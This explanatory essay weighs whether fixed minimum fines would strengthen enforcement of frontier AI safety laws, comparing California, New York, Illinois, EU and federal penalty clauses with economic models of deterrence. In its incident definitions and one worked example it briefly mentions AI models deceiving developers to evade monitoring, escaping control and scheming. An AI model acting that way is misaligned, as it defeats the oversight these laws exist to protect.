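# Do fixed, non-waivable penalties make frontier AI safety rules easier or harder to enforce?

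## What a fixed penalty is, and what frontier AI laws provide now

A fixed penalty is a punishment whose amount, or minimum amount, a statute sets in advance, regardless of the circumstances of the case. Speeding tickets often work this way. For most fines on companies, the legislature sets only a maximum, and a regulator or judge chooses an amount within that limit based on how serious the breach was. A law's penalty cap is the most it allows for one violation, and its penalty floor is the least. A fixed penalty is non-waivable if no regulator, prosecutor or court may reduce, suspend or forgive it once the government has established a violation.

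The distinction matters for AI because governments have recently begun to write safety rules for the companies that train the most powerful models. Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each enacted such a law, and the European Union's AI Act applies to the same companies. All of these laws set maximum penalties. A bill in the US Senate would instead set a minimum fine of $1 million for every day of a violation. Whether such a minimum would make the rules easier or harder to enforce depends a good deal on how prosecutors, juries and companies behave. It also depends on which parts of the penalty the statute fixes, and "mandatory fine" can mean several different things.

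### The companies and their duties

*California SB 53* (2025), as archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. The EU's most demanding duties start at a tenth of that computing threshold, 10^25 operations.

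A large developer's main duty in all three states is to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to prevent one, how it secures its model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and how it responds when something goes wrong. The state lists the topics the framework must cover but does not dictate the contents in detail. A company that breaches its own framework breaks the law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around this approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, defends it by arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

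Developers must also report critical safety incidents. The three state laws recognise four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test built to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

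In these laws, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, a model must help make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. Only the deception category can apply when nobody is harmed, which matters for the incidents of 2026.

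California gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report an incident. New York and Illinois give 72 hours (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and that period can start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large ones, so a company with $400 million in revenue that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under those clauses.

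### Four places where a penalty can be rigid

Suppose a large developer learns on a Monday morning that one of its models has deceived staff to evade monitoring. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline falls on Thursday morning. The company's lawyers disagree about whether the event meets the legal definition of a reportable incident, and the company files a complete and accurate report on Saturday, two days late.

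Under New York's law, a court could fine the company up to $1 million for this, and might well choose a small sum. If the statute instead made the amount rigid by setting a minimum of $1 million a day, the court would have to impose at least $2 million, regardless of the honest doubt or the quality of the report.

A statute can fix the size of a penalty and still let a regulator settle for less, or let a court cancel part of the fine because the company corrected the problem quickly. Words like "not less than" bind a judge who enters judgment, but they do not, on their own, stop the government from settling beforehand. To make a penalty non-waivable at every stage, a legislature has to add a separate rule.

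A statute can also provide that the attorney general "may" sue or "shall" sue. With "may", the attorney general could decide not to sue the company in the example over its late report, however high the minimum penalty.

Finally, penalties differ in what triggers them. Some apply to any breach, even an innocent one, which lawyers call strict liability. Others apply only if the government shows that the company acted knowingly, or at least carelessly. If the lawyers' doubt was genuine, a high floor that applies only to knowing violations would not cover the Saturday report, but the same floor with strict liability would.

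Legislatures can make each of these choices independently. New York already has a small penalty whose amount is fixed but which officials can choose not to impose. A developer that operates without filing a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, but the state office in charge "may" levy it and must first hold a hearing. A legislature could also do the reverse, requiring a suit over every late report but letting the judge set the fine.

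### Why a floor does not oblige anyone to sue

American law gives officials wide freedom not to enforce, and a penalty floor does not remove it. The leading case is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for that purpose, and sued when it declined. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action, because the agency is better placed to weigh whether it has the resources, whether it would win, and whether the case fits its priorities. The presumption gives way where Congress has given the agency guidelines for using its enforcement powers.

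A minimum fine is not a guideline of that kind, because it governs what a court does about a proven violation, not which violations are pursued. *Heckler* applies to federal agencies, and state attorneys general work under their own states' law, but the state AI statutes create no duty to sue either. Private parties can't collect the penalty themselves. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits, while California has no express bar but reserves civil penalties to its attorney general.

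So a rule can carry an enormous penalty and still be weak. A rule is enforceable, in the sense that matters here, if officials find, charge, prove and penalise its violations often enough to change what companies do. That is a chain with five links:

1. Detection. Someone in government learns of the violation, often because the company reported it (self-reporting), or because an employee or an auditor did.
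2. Charge. An official decides to bring a case, and brings it for this violation. Choosing a lesser charge or none, to escape a fixed penalty, is charge avoidance.
3. Proof. A judge or jury finds that the violation occurred. A refusal to find it despite sufficient evidence, because the punishment seems too harsh, is nullification.
4. Collection. The company pays, after any appeal or settlement.
5. Changed conduct. The company, and others watching, behave differently.

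The first four links determine the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the probability that the company ever pays it. This quantity is central to the economist Gary Becker's model of punishment. In a made-up example, the fine is $1 million, the chance of detection is 50%, the chance of a charge after detection is 80%, and the chance of proof after a charge is 75%. The company then has a 30% chance of paying, and the expected penalty is $300,000. If the fine rises to $10 million, and officials find it so harsh that they bring a charge in only 4% of the cases they detect, the chance of paying falls to 1.5% and the expected penalty to $150,000, so the larger fine deters half as much. If officials kept charging at the old rate, the expected penalty would be $3 million. Most of the disagreement about fixed penalties is over whether officials would bring fewer charges or keep charging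 at the old rate.

### The penalty clauses compared

The table sets out the laws and the two most relevant federal bills as they stood in early December 2026. For the state laws, it draws on AGORA's copy of the California law, the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The federal bills are the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House and the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the Senate.

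| Law or bill | Status | Penalty | Floor or cap | Incident report due | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Up to $1 million per violation, by severity | Cap only | 15 days | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for having no disclosure statement | Cap, plus a small fixed daily sum | 72 hours | State attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services for the daily sum |
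| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Enacted; disclosure duty from 1 January 2027, framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Same amounts as New York | Cap, plus a small fixed daily sum | 72 hours | State attorney general; the state emergency management agency for the daily sum |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 (general-purpose models) | Applies since 2 August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Cap only | "Without undue delay" | European Commission |
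| EU AI Act, Article 99 (banned practices and other AI systems) | Applies since 2 August 2025 | Up to 7% or €35 million for banned practices; up to 3% or €15 million for most other breaches | Cap only | Separate rules for high-risk systems | National authorities |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million per violation per day for breaching an emergency order; $10,000 a day for having no disclosure statement | Caps, plus a fixed daily sum | 72 hours | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |
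| S. 2938 | Bill | At least $1 million per day | Floor, no cap | None | Not specified |

Every law in force or awaiting its start date sets a maximum penalty for serious safety violations but no minimum. The only large minimum in the table is in S. 2938. New York and Illinois have a fixed penalty, but it is $1,000 a day and applies to the disclosure statement, so a developer that went a year without filing would owe $365,000.

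California's SB 53, as enacted, has a single cap of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. Some summaries still list a $10 million tier because an earlier version of the bill allowed fines of up to that amount. The enacted cap is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. At the signing ceremony for Illinois's law, the state's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, whose office will bring cases under it, seemed to concede that its penalties might also be too low. *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*, a briefing by the law firm Fisher Phillips, quotes him as saying, "One could argue that $3 million is not enough ..."

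None of the three state laws specifies how to count violations when a failure continues. If a developer leaves its framework unpublished for six months, that could count as one violation or as about 180, one for each day. The counting method could change the maximum penalty more than any difference between the laws' stated caps.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the cap grows with the company once turnover passes €500 million. A developer with €10 billion in turnover faces a maximum of €300 million. The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and it must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach when setting the amount. The Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In its amount, its trigger and the scope for reducing it, this is about as far from a fixed penalty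 as a fining power can be. The Commission is also the sole enforcer for these models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, so if it chooses not to act, no other authority can.

The FRONTIER Act has the most carefully graded penalties of the texts. It would fix a penalty of $10,000 a day for operating without a disclosure statement. For breaches of the framework, audit and reporting duties, it would allow up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. The highest penalties would be for breaching emergency orders, which the Secretary of Commerce could use to suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, puts the maximum for breaching such an order at $10 million per violation per day and adds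 that willful breaches are crimes. Grading penalties in this way creates what economists call marginal deterrence, because a company already guilty of a lesser offence still has something to lose by committing a worse one.

The bill would also widen the duty to report by dropping the injury condition from the weight-theft and loss-of-control categories. A developer would then have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt. The penalty for not reporting would apply to every frontier developer, large or not.

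### What the Senate bill's floor covers

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy and require every developer above the 10^26 threshold to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights when the Secretary of Energy asks for them. No one could deploy an advanced system without complying. Under the bill's one-sentence penalty provision, a violator "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day of the violation."

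Over a year, that comes to at least $365 million, which is also the most the FRONTIER Act would allow for a single ordinary violation lasting a year. A court could lower that amount as far as it thought right under the House bill, but could only raise it under the Senate bill.

The clause does not require knowledge or carelessness and has no exception for good faith. A developer that withholds one data file because it sincerely believes the request exceeds the Secretary's powers would face the same daily minimum as a developer that ignores the programme and releases its model anyway. Because the penalty has no cap, a judge could punish the second developer more heavily, so some marginal deterrence remains, but it depends entirely on penalties above the minimum.

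S. 2938 does not specify who would bring cases or how the fine would be imposed, and it does not mention settlement or waiver. The phrase "shall be fined" is common in federal criminal statutes, but nothing else in the bill describes a violation as a crime. The difference would matter a great deal, because a criminal case requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. On its text, the bill fixes both the amount of the fine and what triggers it, so a judge could not waive it. The executive branch would still decide whether to sue, as it did in *Heckler*, and could probably settle.

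The bill also does not require companies to report incidents. It defines an "adverse AI incident" broadly enough to include "scheming behavior" by a model, but uses the term to describe what the government's tests should look for. Any argument that this floor would discourage companies from reporting incidents therefore applies only to a law that combines a similar floor with a reporting duty like New York's.

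### Where the bills stand

Of the three state laws, only California's lets an attorney general seek a penalty today. New York's will do so from 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety and Transparency Law for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers there must file disclosure statements from 1 January 2027 but have until 2028 to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

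If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its preemption clause intact, the Act's penalties would largely replace the states'. According to Trahan's summary, the clause would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and it targets the California, New York and Illinois statutes.

Neither bill is close to passage. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees the same day. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill had yet reached the House floor. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then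 lapses. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that new AI legislation would have to survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation.

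## The case for fixed penalties: deterrence and commitment

Supporters of a large minimum fine for AI developers worry about two weaknesses in existing laws. A maximum of $1 million may be too small to influence a company that earns billions. Officials who are free to reduce fines may also do so nearly every time, in which case a higher maximum wouldn't help much. Economists have studied both problems, mostly in other settings. They have examined the size of fines in research on crime, and official discretion in research on inflation and flood control.

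### How large a fine has to be

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking the law like any other choice, in which people weigh expected gains against expected losses. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, set out a simple form of the model. Let g be a company's gain from a violation, f the fine, and p the probability that the company ends up paying it. A risk-neutral company regards a 10% chance of losing $100 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $10 million, so it will commit the violation only if its gain exceeds the expected fine (g > pf).

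So a fine has to exceed g/p to stop the violation. Becker had a slightly different aim, which was to make offenders bear the harm they cause. If h is the harm, the expected penalty equals the harm when pf = h, and the right fine is:

f = h/p

If the offender is certain to pay, the fine should equal the harm. If the offender pays one time in three, the fine should be three times the harm, which is how Becker justified the triple damages that American courts award in antitrust suits. Polinsky and Shavell trace this reasoning to Jeremy Bentham in 1789.

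Under this rule, a company whose gain exceeds the harm will commit the violation and pay the fine. Becker thought it should, because society as a whole comes out ahead. That is uncomfortable in a safety law, but it matters only if the gain from some violations exceeds the harm. If the harm always exceeds the gain, h/p is larger than g/p and the fine deters every violation.

A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $95,000 a minute. That was roughly OpenAI's annual rate at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). If such a developer commits a violation that causes $1 billion of harm and has a one-in-five chance of paying a penalty, Becker's formula gives a fine of $5 billion. The table compares this with the penalties in the laws and the Senate bill.

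| Penalty | Amount | Share of a year's revenue | Expected penalty at one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's cap for one violation | $1 million | 0.002% (about ten minutes) | $200,000 |
| S. 2938's minimum, for a violation lasting a year | $365 million | 0.7% | $73 million |
| EU cap for general-purpose models | $1.5 billion | 3% | $300 million |
| Becker's fine for $1 billion of harm | $5 billion | 10% | $1 billion |

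The company would bear one five-thousandth of the harm under California's cap, and less than a third even under the EU's cap, the largest in force.

The revenue column, which people usually quote, is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company decides by comparing the fine with its gain. A $1 million fine cancels a $1 million gain at a small firm and a huge one alike. Becker argued that fines should depend on the harm done and not directly on the offender's income. Bentham, by contrast, thought a fixed sum was "in the highest degree unequal" and wanted each offender to pay a set share of their fortune, which is close to the EU's use of a percentage of turnover.

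Revenue still helps estimate the gain from a violation, because the same shortcut is usually worth more to a larger company. Suppose a new model would raise the developer's revenue by 10%, or $5 billion a year, and skipping a required safety test would let the company release it a month early. The extra month would bring in about $400 million. If half of that is left after costs, the gain is $200 million, and with a one-in-five chance of being fined, the fine has to exceed $1 billion to make the test worth doing. The Senate bill's minimum fine would total $30 million over thirty days.

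Polinsky and Shavell thought that fines on companies were generally too low. They described penalties for breaking American health and safety rules as often tiny compared with the companies' assets, and cited a 1989 study by Cohen in which the monetary sanctions on convicted corporations averaged 33% of the harm. That figure leaves out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits, so the companies paid more in total, and it is decades old. But a fine of 33% of the harm is well short of h/p, which also allows for offenders who escape punishment.

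The main reason for a government to raise fines instead of catching more offenders is to save money. Catching offenders takes inspectors, lawyers and courts, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another. If a government halves the chance of catching a violation and doubles the fine, a company that is neutral about risk expects to lose just as much as before, and the government spends less on enforcement. Polinsky and Shavell show that in the simplest version of the model, this reasoning leads to a fine equal to the offender's entire wealth, with a correspondingly low chance of detection. They note that many scholars find the result unrealistic, and it weakens if offenders dislike risk or if worse offences need heavier punishment. Still, a state could never afford to watch every training run, so a cheap substitute for inspectors would understandably appeal to it.

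Higher fines can't always make up for less detection. Becker reported a common belief among people with experience as judges that offenders respond more to the likelihood of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. In his model, that is true only of people who like taking risks. It is unclear whether AI companies do, but if so, doubling the fine while halving detection would produce more violations.

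### Why take away the power to forgive

None of this requires a minimum penalty. A legislature could set a maximum of $5 billion and let judges and attorneys general choose the amount, as the EU does with its percentage cap. Justifying a minimum requires a further argument about what officials do after a violation.

Suppose proper safeguards would cost a developer $100 million, the law allows fines of up to $5 billion, and detection is certain. The company skips the safeguards and an accident follows. The attorney general must now decide whether to sue or settle. A lawsuit would take years and cost the state perhaps $20 million. The fine would not undo the harm or, on Becker's accounting, make society richer, since the state gains exactly what the shareholders lose. The company also employs thousands of people, and government agencies may depend on its products. A settlement of $30 million,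 with a promise to do better, looks like a sensible use of public money.

But the company could work all of this out beforehand. If it expects to settle for $30 million, it has no reason to spend $100 million on safeguards, even though the maximum penalty is $5 billion. If the attorney general could not accept less than $5 billion, the company would buy the safeguards and there would be no violation to penalize.

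Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave this problem its general form, which economists call time inconsistency. Their simplest example is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. It could discourage building by refusing to build dams, but nobody would believe a promise to refuse, because once the houses exist, protecting them is the better decision. So people build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams.

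Their model makes the mistake precise. In a two-period version, a policymaker wants to maximise a measure of social welfare:

S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are what private parties do in each period, and π₁ and π₂ are the policies. What people do in the first period depends on the policy they expect in the second. By the second period, x₁ can no longer change, so a policymaker choosing the best available π₂ ignores the effect that expectations about π₂ had on x₁. A plan chosen at the outset would include that effect. The two approaches give the same policy only if expectations about π₂ don't influence x₁, or if changes in x₁ don't affect welfare. For AI penalties, x₁ is the company's spending on safeguards and π₂ is the penalty after an accident, and neither exception plausibly applies.

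Kydland and Prescott argued that a fixed rule works better than a series of discretionary decisions, even when each decision is the best one available at the time. Their case for removing discretion therefore doesn't depend on policymakers being corrupt, ignorant or short-sighted, or, as they put it, "stupid or evil". They advised that a rule should be simple and easy to understand, so that everyone can see when an official departs from it, and that the legislature should make it slow to change except in emergencies. A minimum of $1 million for each day of a violation is simple enough that anyone can check it by counting the days.

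The economist Thomas Schelling had already made a related point about bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A house buyer willing to pay $20,000 can make an enforceable bet with a third party not to pay more than $16,000. The bet makes it too expensive to offer more, so the buyer can show it to the seller and get the house for $16,000. Similarly, an official who has no power to reduce a fine is in a stronger position than one who only says they won't.

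The nearest parallel is probably banking. Money and Banking's primer *Time Consistency* includes prudential regulation, the supervision of banks' financial soundness, among its three main examples. When a large bank is in trouble, leniency is often the least disruptive choice in the short term, but banks that expect it have a reason to take more risk. A government that regards its leading AI companies as strategically important would be similarly tempted to be lenient with them.

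This argument is good, but there are ways around the problem without a minimum fine. The flood-plain government deals with thousands of homeowners, most of whom will build only once. An attorney general would deal with a few large developers year after year, and could reasonably choose to be tough in the first case so that the others take notice. That gives the official a reason to consider how a settlement now will affect safeguards later, the reason Kydland and Prescott thought was missing. How much this helps depends on how long officials stay in office. State attorneys general are mostly elected, and the benefits of a reputation for toughness may go to a successor.

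A floor would also solve only part of the problem. Because S. 2938 binds only the judge, the temptation would arise earlier, when the government decides whether to sue or settle. The floor would still affect the settlement, because a company that refused an offer would face a large, known minimum at trial, and the government's lawyers could truthfully say that no judge could go lower. But the attorney general in the example above did not want to go to trial, and a minimum that applies only at trial does little to change that.

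### Lobbying, and fines that work as prices

Time inconsistency is a problem even for officials who care only about the public interest. Supporters of fixed penalties usually also worry about regulatory capture, the tendency of a regulator to end up serving the industry it oversees because the companies care intensely about each decision and most of the public doesn't notice. Whenever an official may reduce a fine, the company has another opportunity to plead, hire the official's former colleagues, or warn about lost jobs. With a minimum penalty that officials can't reduce, the company has to make its case once, in public, when the legislature sets the minimum.

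AI companies are active in that fight. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported for the San Francisco Public Press that legislators weakened California's law after the technology industry lobbied them, and traded away safety and liability provisions. In October 2026 Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than under current law. This is one journalist's reading of a draft, but it concerns the company that has most publicly asked for strict rules.

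Both episodes involve lobbying over the text of a law, and there is no record yet of how AI companies lobby officials who are deciding on a particular fine. If companies can weaken a statute before it passes, they can also weaken or remove a minimum fine. The capture argument is an argument for moving the decision to the legislature, where more people are watching, and it works only if the legislature resists lobbying better than the regulator would.

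A small fine might also be worse than none, because companies could come to see it as the price of a violation. The standard evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to stay behind with the children. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of week 5, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels (a little under $3) for each child collected more than ten minutes late, added to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. The other four centres served as a control group. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

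| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in force | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four control centres | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled at the centres that introduced a fine, and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not rule out either. The fine may have led parents to conclude that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Before it, they had to guess how the centre would react to repeated lateness, and might have feared that it would exclude their child. Or the fine may have changed the meaning of being late, so that parents who had felt they were imposing on a teacher's kindness now felt they were buying an extra service.

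If the information explanation is right, an AI developer that reads "up to $1 million" in a statute learns the worst that can happen and might plan for it. Before the law existed, it would have had to guess the consequences of a scandal. Under a minimum penalty with no cap, as in S. 2938, a developer cannot learn its maximum loss from the statute.

But the study is weak support for a *fixed* penalty. The fine in Haifa was fixed, automatic and certain, since a teacher was always there to record who came late. The problem was its size, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. The parents also knew the staff personally. A corporation with a legal department probably has less guilt for a fine to remove, and is more likely to have thought of the fine as a price from the beginning. Becker would not have objected, because he saw every punishment as a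 price, whether paid in dollars or months of prison, and thought the legislature's job was to set it high enough.

### What supporters of tougher AI penalties argue

Advocates of tougher AI laws have mostly made a simpler case than the economists. When Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, they presented it as a way to get information out of the companies. Hawley's office argued in its press release, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), that the technology's risks were growing "unchecked and underreported". On that account, the fine is there to make sure developers hand the information over.

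Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls the minimum fine of $1 million a day "high enough to bite even the sector's largest companies". That is doubtful for the largest. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $137 million a day, so the minimum would be less than 1% of its revenue for each day it kept selling an illegally released model. The fine would deter such a company if a judge went far above the minimum, or if the company had little to gain from breaking the rule. The bill would also cover a developer with $100 million in annual revenue if it trained a large enough model, and a year of minimum fines would be more than three times that revenue.

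Other supporters care more about the precedent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works to prevent the premature development of superintelligent AI, published a favourable analysis of the bill. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports mandatory disclosure before deployment and lists among the bill's benefits a "precedent for imposing costs, even small ones, on AI development". It does not discuss the size of the fine. If the purpose is to establish that government can impose costs at all, neither the exact amount nor a judge's power to reduce it matters much.

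Some lawmakers want to raise the cost of violations without relying on public officials. In October 2026, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat circulated draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers for damages. In Becker's model, private suits raise p, because the company no longer escapes when an official decides not to act. They also tie what the company pays to the harm. Victims have little reason to forgive, which answers some of the worry about discretion. But no one can sue for damages until there is a victim, and most of the violations that the state AI laws cover, such as failing to publish a framework, don't have one.

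### Why this does not amount to a case for one fixed amount

Under Becker's formula, the fine depends on both the harm and the chance of detection, so a single daily minimum can be far too high for one violation and far too low for another. If a company files an honest incident report two days late, causing $100,000 of harm, and the state is 90% likely to catch it because the company itself supplies the date, the formula gives a fine of about $111,000. If a company hides a theft of its model weights for a year, with an expected harm of $500 million and a one in ten chance of discovery and payment, the formula gives $5 billion. A minimum of $1 million a day would produce $2 million for the late report, about 18 times the formula's fine, and $365 million for the concealment, about a fourteenth of the formula's fine.

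With a floor, a judge can raise a fine that is too low for a grave violation but cannot reduce one that is too high for a minor violation. By Becker's own standard, then, the main drawback of a floor is that it overcharges for minor violations. A floor also does less for commitment in the gravest cases. The right fine there is far above the floor, so the company's penalty would still depend on the discretion that the floor was meant to remove.

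The commitment argument doesn't require a single amount either. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can tell policymakers to do the same thing in all circumstances, such as "no flood relief, period", or specify different responses to different circumstances. Both are rules because they constrain the policymaker in advance. A statute could set one penalty for a late report and another for a concealed one, with a fixed discount for companies that come forward within a week, and leave an official no more room for leniency than a single amount would. Such a statute is harder to draft, because the legislature has to anticipate the relevant circumstances, and each extra category gives lawyers something to argue about.

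Polinsky and Shavell give another reason to favour very high penalties for breaking a rule, as opposed to causing harm. If a company can avoid the fine by complying, and the fine is high enough to make it comply, then nobody ever pays, and the size of the fine does society no harm. They add that this holds only if the company knows what the rule requires and the court judges its conduct correctly. "Critical safety incident" is a new legal term that no court has interpreted, so honest mistakes are likely for some years, and a fixed penalty would apply to those too.

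Limited assets cause a more serious difficulty. An offender can't pay more than it has, so if its wealth is w, the highest useful fine is the smaller of h/p and w. When h/p is larger, the company is underdeterred however high the statutory fine is. Suppose an AI system causes $1 trillion of damage, its developer could raise at most $100 billion, and the chance of a penalty is again one in five. The formula gives a fine of $5 trillion, but the company's expected loss is at most $20 billion, or 2% of the harm. Becker accepted that fines could not be the only punishment where the harm exceeds the offender's resources, and wrote that prison or something similar would have to supplement them.

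A partial answer is to punish the dangerous act without waiting for the harm. Polinsky and Shavell use the example of a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank, with a 10% chance of a leak that would do $10 million of damage. The law can fine the company $10 million if the tank leaks, or $1 million for using the tank at all. Both fines deter equally well if the company can pay them, but a company with $2 million can pay only the smaller one. The same reasoning supports the approach of the state AI laws, which penalise a developer for ignoring its own safety framework or hiding an incident, whether or not a disaster follows. If a breach carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion. If the developer has only a one-in-five chance of having to pay, the fine must be $5 billion to match that harm. A developer with $50 billion in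 revenue might be able to pay that over time.

That result is very sensitive to the probability of disaster, which nobody knows. If the chance is one in a million, the expected harm is $1 million and the fine should be $5 million, or five days of the Senate bill's minimum. Polinsky and Shavell list this among the drawbacks of fining acts, since the expected harm from an act may be hard to calculate, whereas actual harm, if it happens, is relatively easy to establish. For rare catastrophes, any fine will be a guess, whether Congress or a judge sets it. But Congress can set it before the company decides what to do, when it can still affect the decision.

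All of these calculations hold the probability of conviction, p, constant as the fine, f, rises. Becker suspected that p would fall, because judges and juries might be unwilling to convict if the punishment were very high. He pointed to England in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, where the law prescribed death for many lesser crimes but the courts seldom carried it out.

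## The case against: how a harsher fixed penalty can weaken enforcement

Becker's formula lets a government raise a fine without changing the chance that anyone pays it, although Becker noticed that a larger fine can lower that chance. Opponents of harsh fixed penalties think this assumption is unrealistic, because jurors, prosecutors, regulators and companies can all find out how large the fine is and do something that makes the government less likely to collect it. If they react strongly enough, raising the fine will lower the penalty that companies expect.

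### Jurors who want to be surer

*Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (Andreoni, 1991) showed that combining rare inspections with maximum fines to save money can backfire when a court convicts only if it has no reasonable doubt. The chance of conviction falls as the penalty rises, so a uniform maximum fine may encourage crime.

The reason is that a jury can make two mistakes. It can punish an innocent company or acquit a guilty one. Let W be how much jurors would regret the wrongful punishment, L how much they would regret the wrongful acquittal, and q how likely they think it is that the company is guilty. In a simple version of the argument, they convict when qL is greater than (1 − q)W, which is the same as:

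q > W / (W + L)

A bigger fine increases W, because an innocent company would lose more if convicted. It doesn't change L, which depends on how serious the violation was. So jurors have to be surer of guilt before they convict.

Suppose L is 10 whatever the fine, and W is 10 for every $1 million of the fine. With a $1 million fine, jurors will convict if they are more than 50% sure of guilt, but with a $9 million fine they have to be more than 90% sure. How many guilty companies escape as a result depends on how strong the evidence usually is. The table compares two made-up cases. In one, the evidence against a guilty company is equally likely to leave jurors at any level of certainty from 0 to 100%. In the other, the likelihood falls steadily as certainty rises, reaching zero at 100%.

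| Fine | Certainty jurors need | Chance of conviction, evidence evenly spread | Expected penalty | Chance of conviction, strong evidence rare | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | 50% | $500,000 | 25% | $250,000 |
| $9 million | 90% | 10% | $900,000 | 1% | $90,000 |
| $99 million | 99% | 1% | $990,000 | 0.01% | $9,900 |

If the strength of evidence is spread evenly across cases, a fine 99 times as large almost doubles the expected penalty. If strong evidence is rare, raising the fine from $1 million to $9 million cuts the expected penalty by almost two-thirds. The date on a late incident report is nearly enough to prove the violation. Proof that a developer knew it had lost control of a model and kept quiet would have to come from the developer's own files or staff, so strong evidence is probably rarer in those cases, as in the right-hand columns.

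The general test is simple. A 1% larger fine increases the expected penalty only if the chance of paying falls by less than 1%. Take a fine of $1 million and a 30% chance of paying, which gives an expected penalty of $300,000, and raise the fine by 1%. If the chance falls by half of one percent, to 29.85%, the expected penalty rises to $301,485. If the chance falls by 2%, to 29.4%, the expected penalty drops to $296,940. In calculus, where p is the chance and f the fine, a higher fine adds to the expected penalty while:

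−(f/p) × (dp/df) < 1

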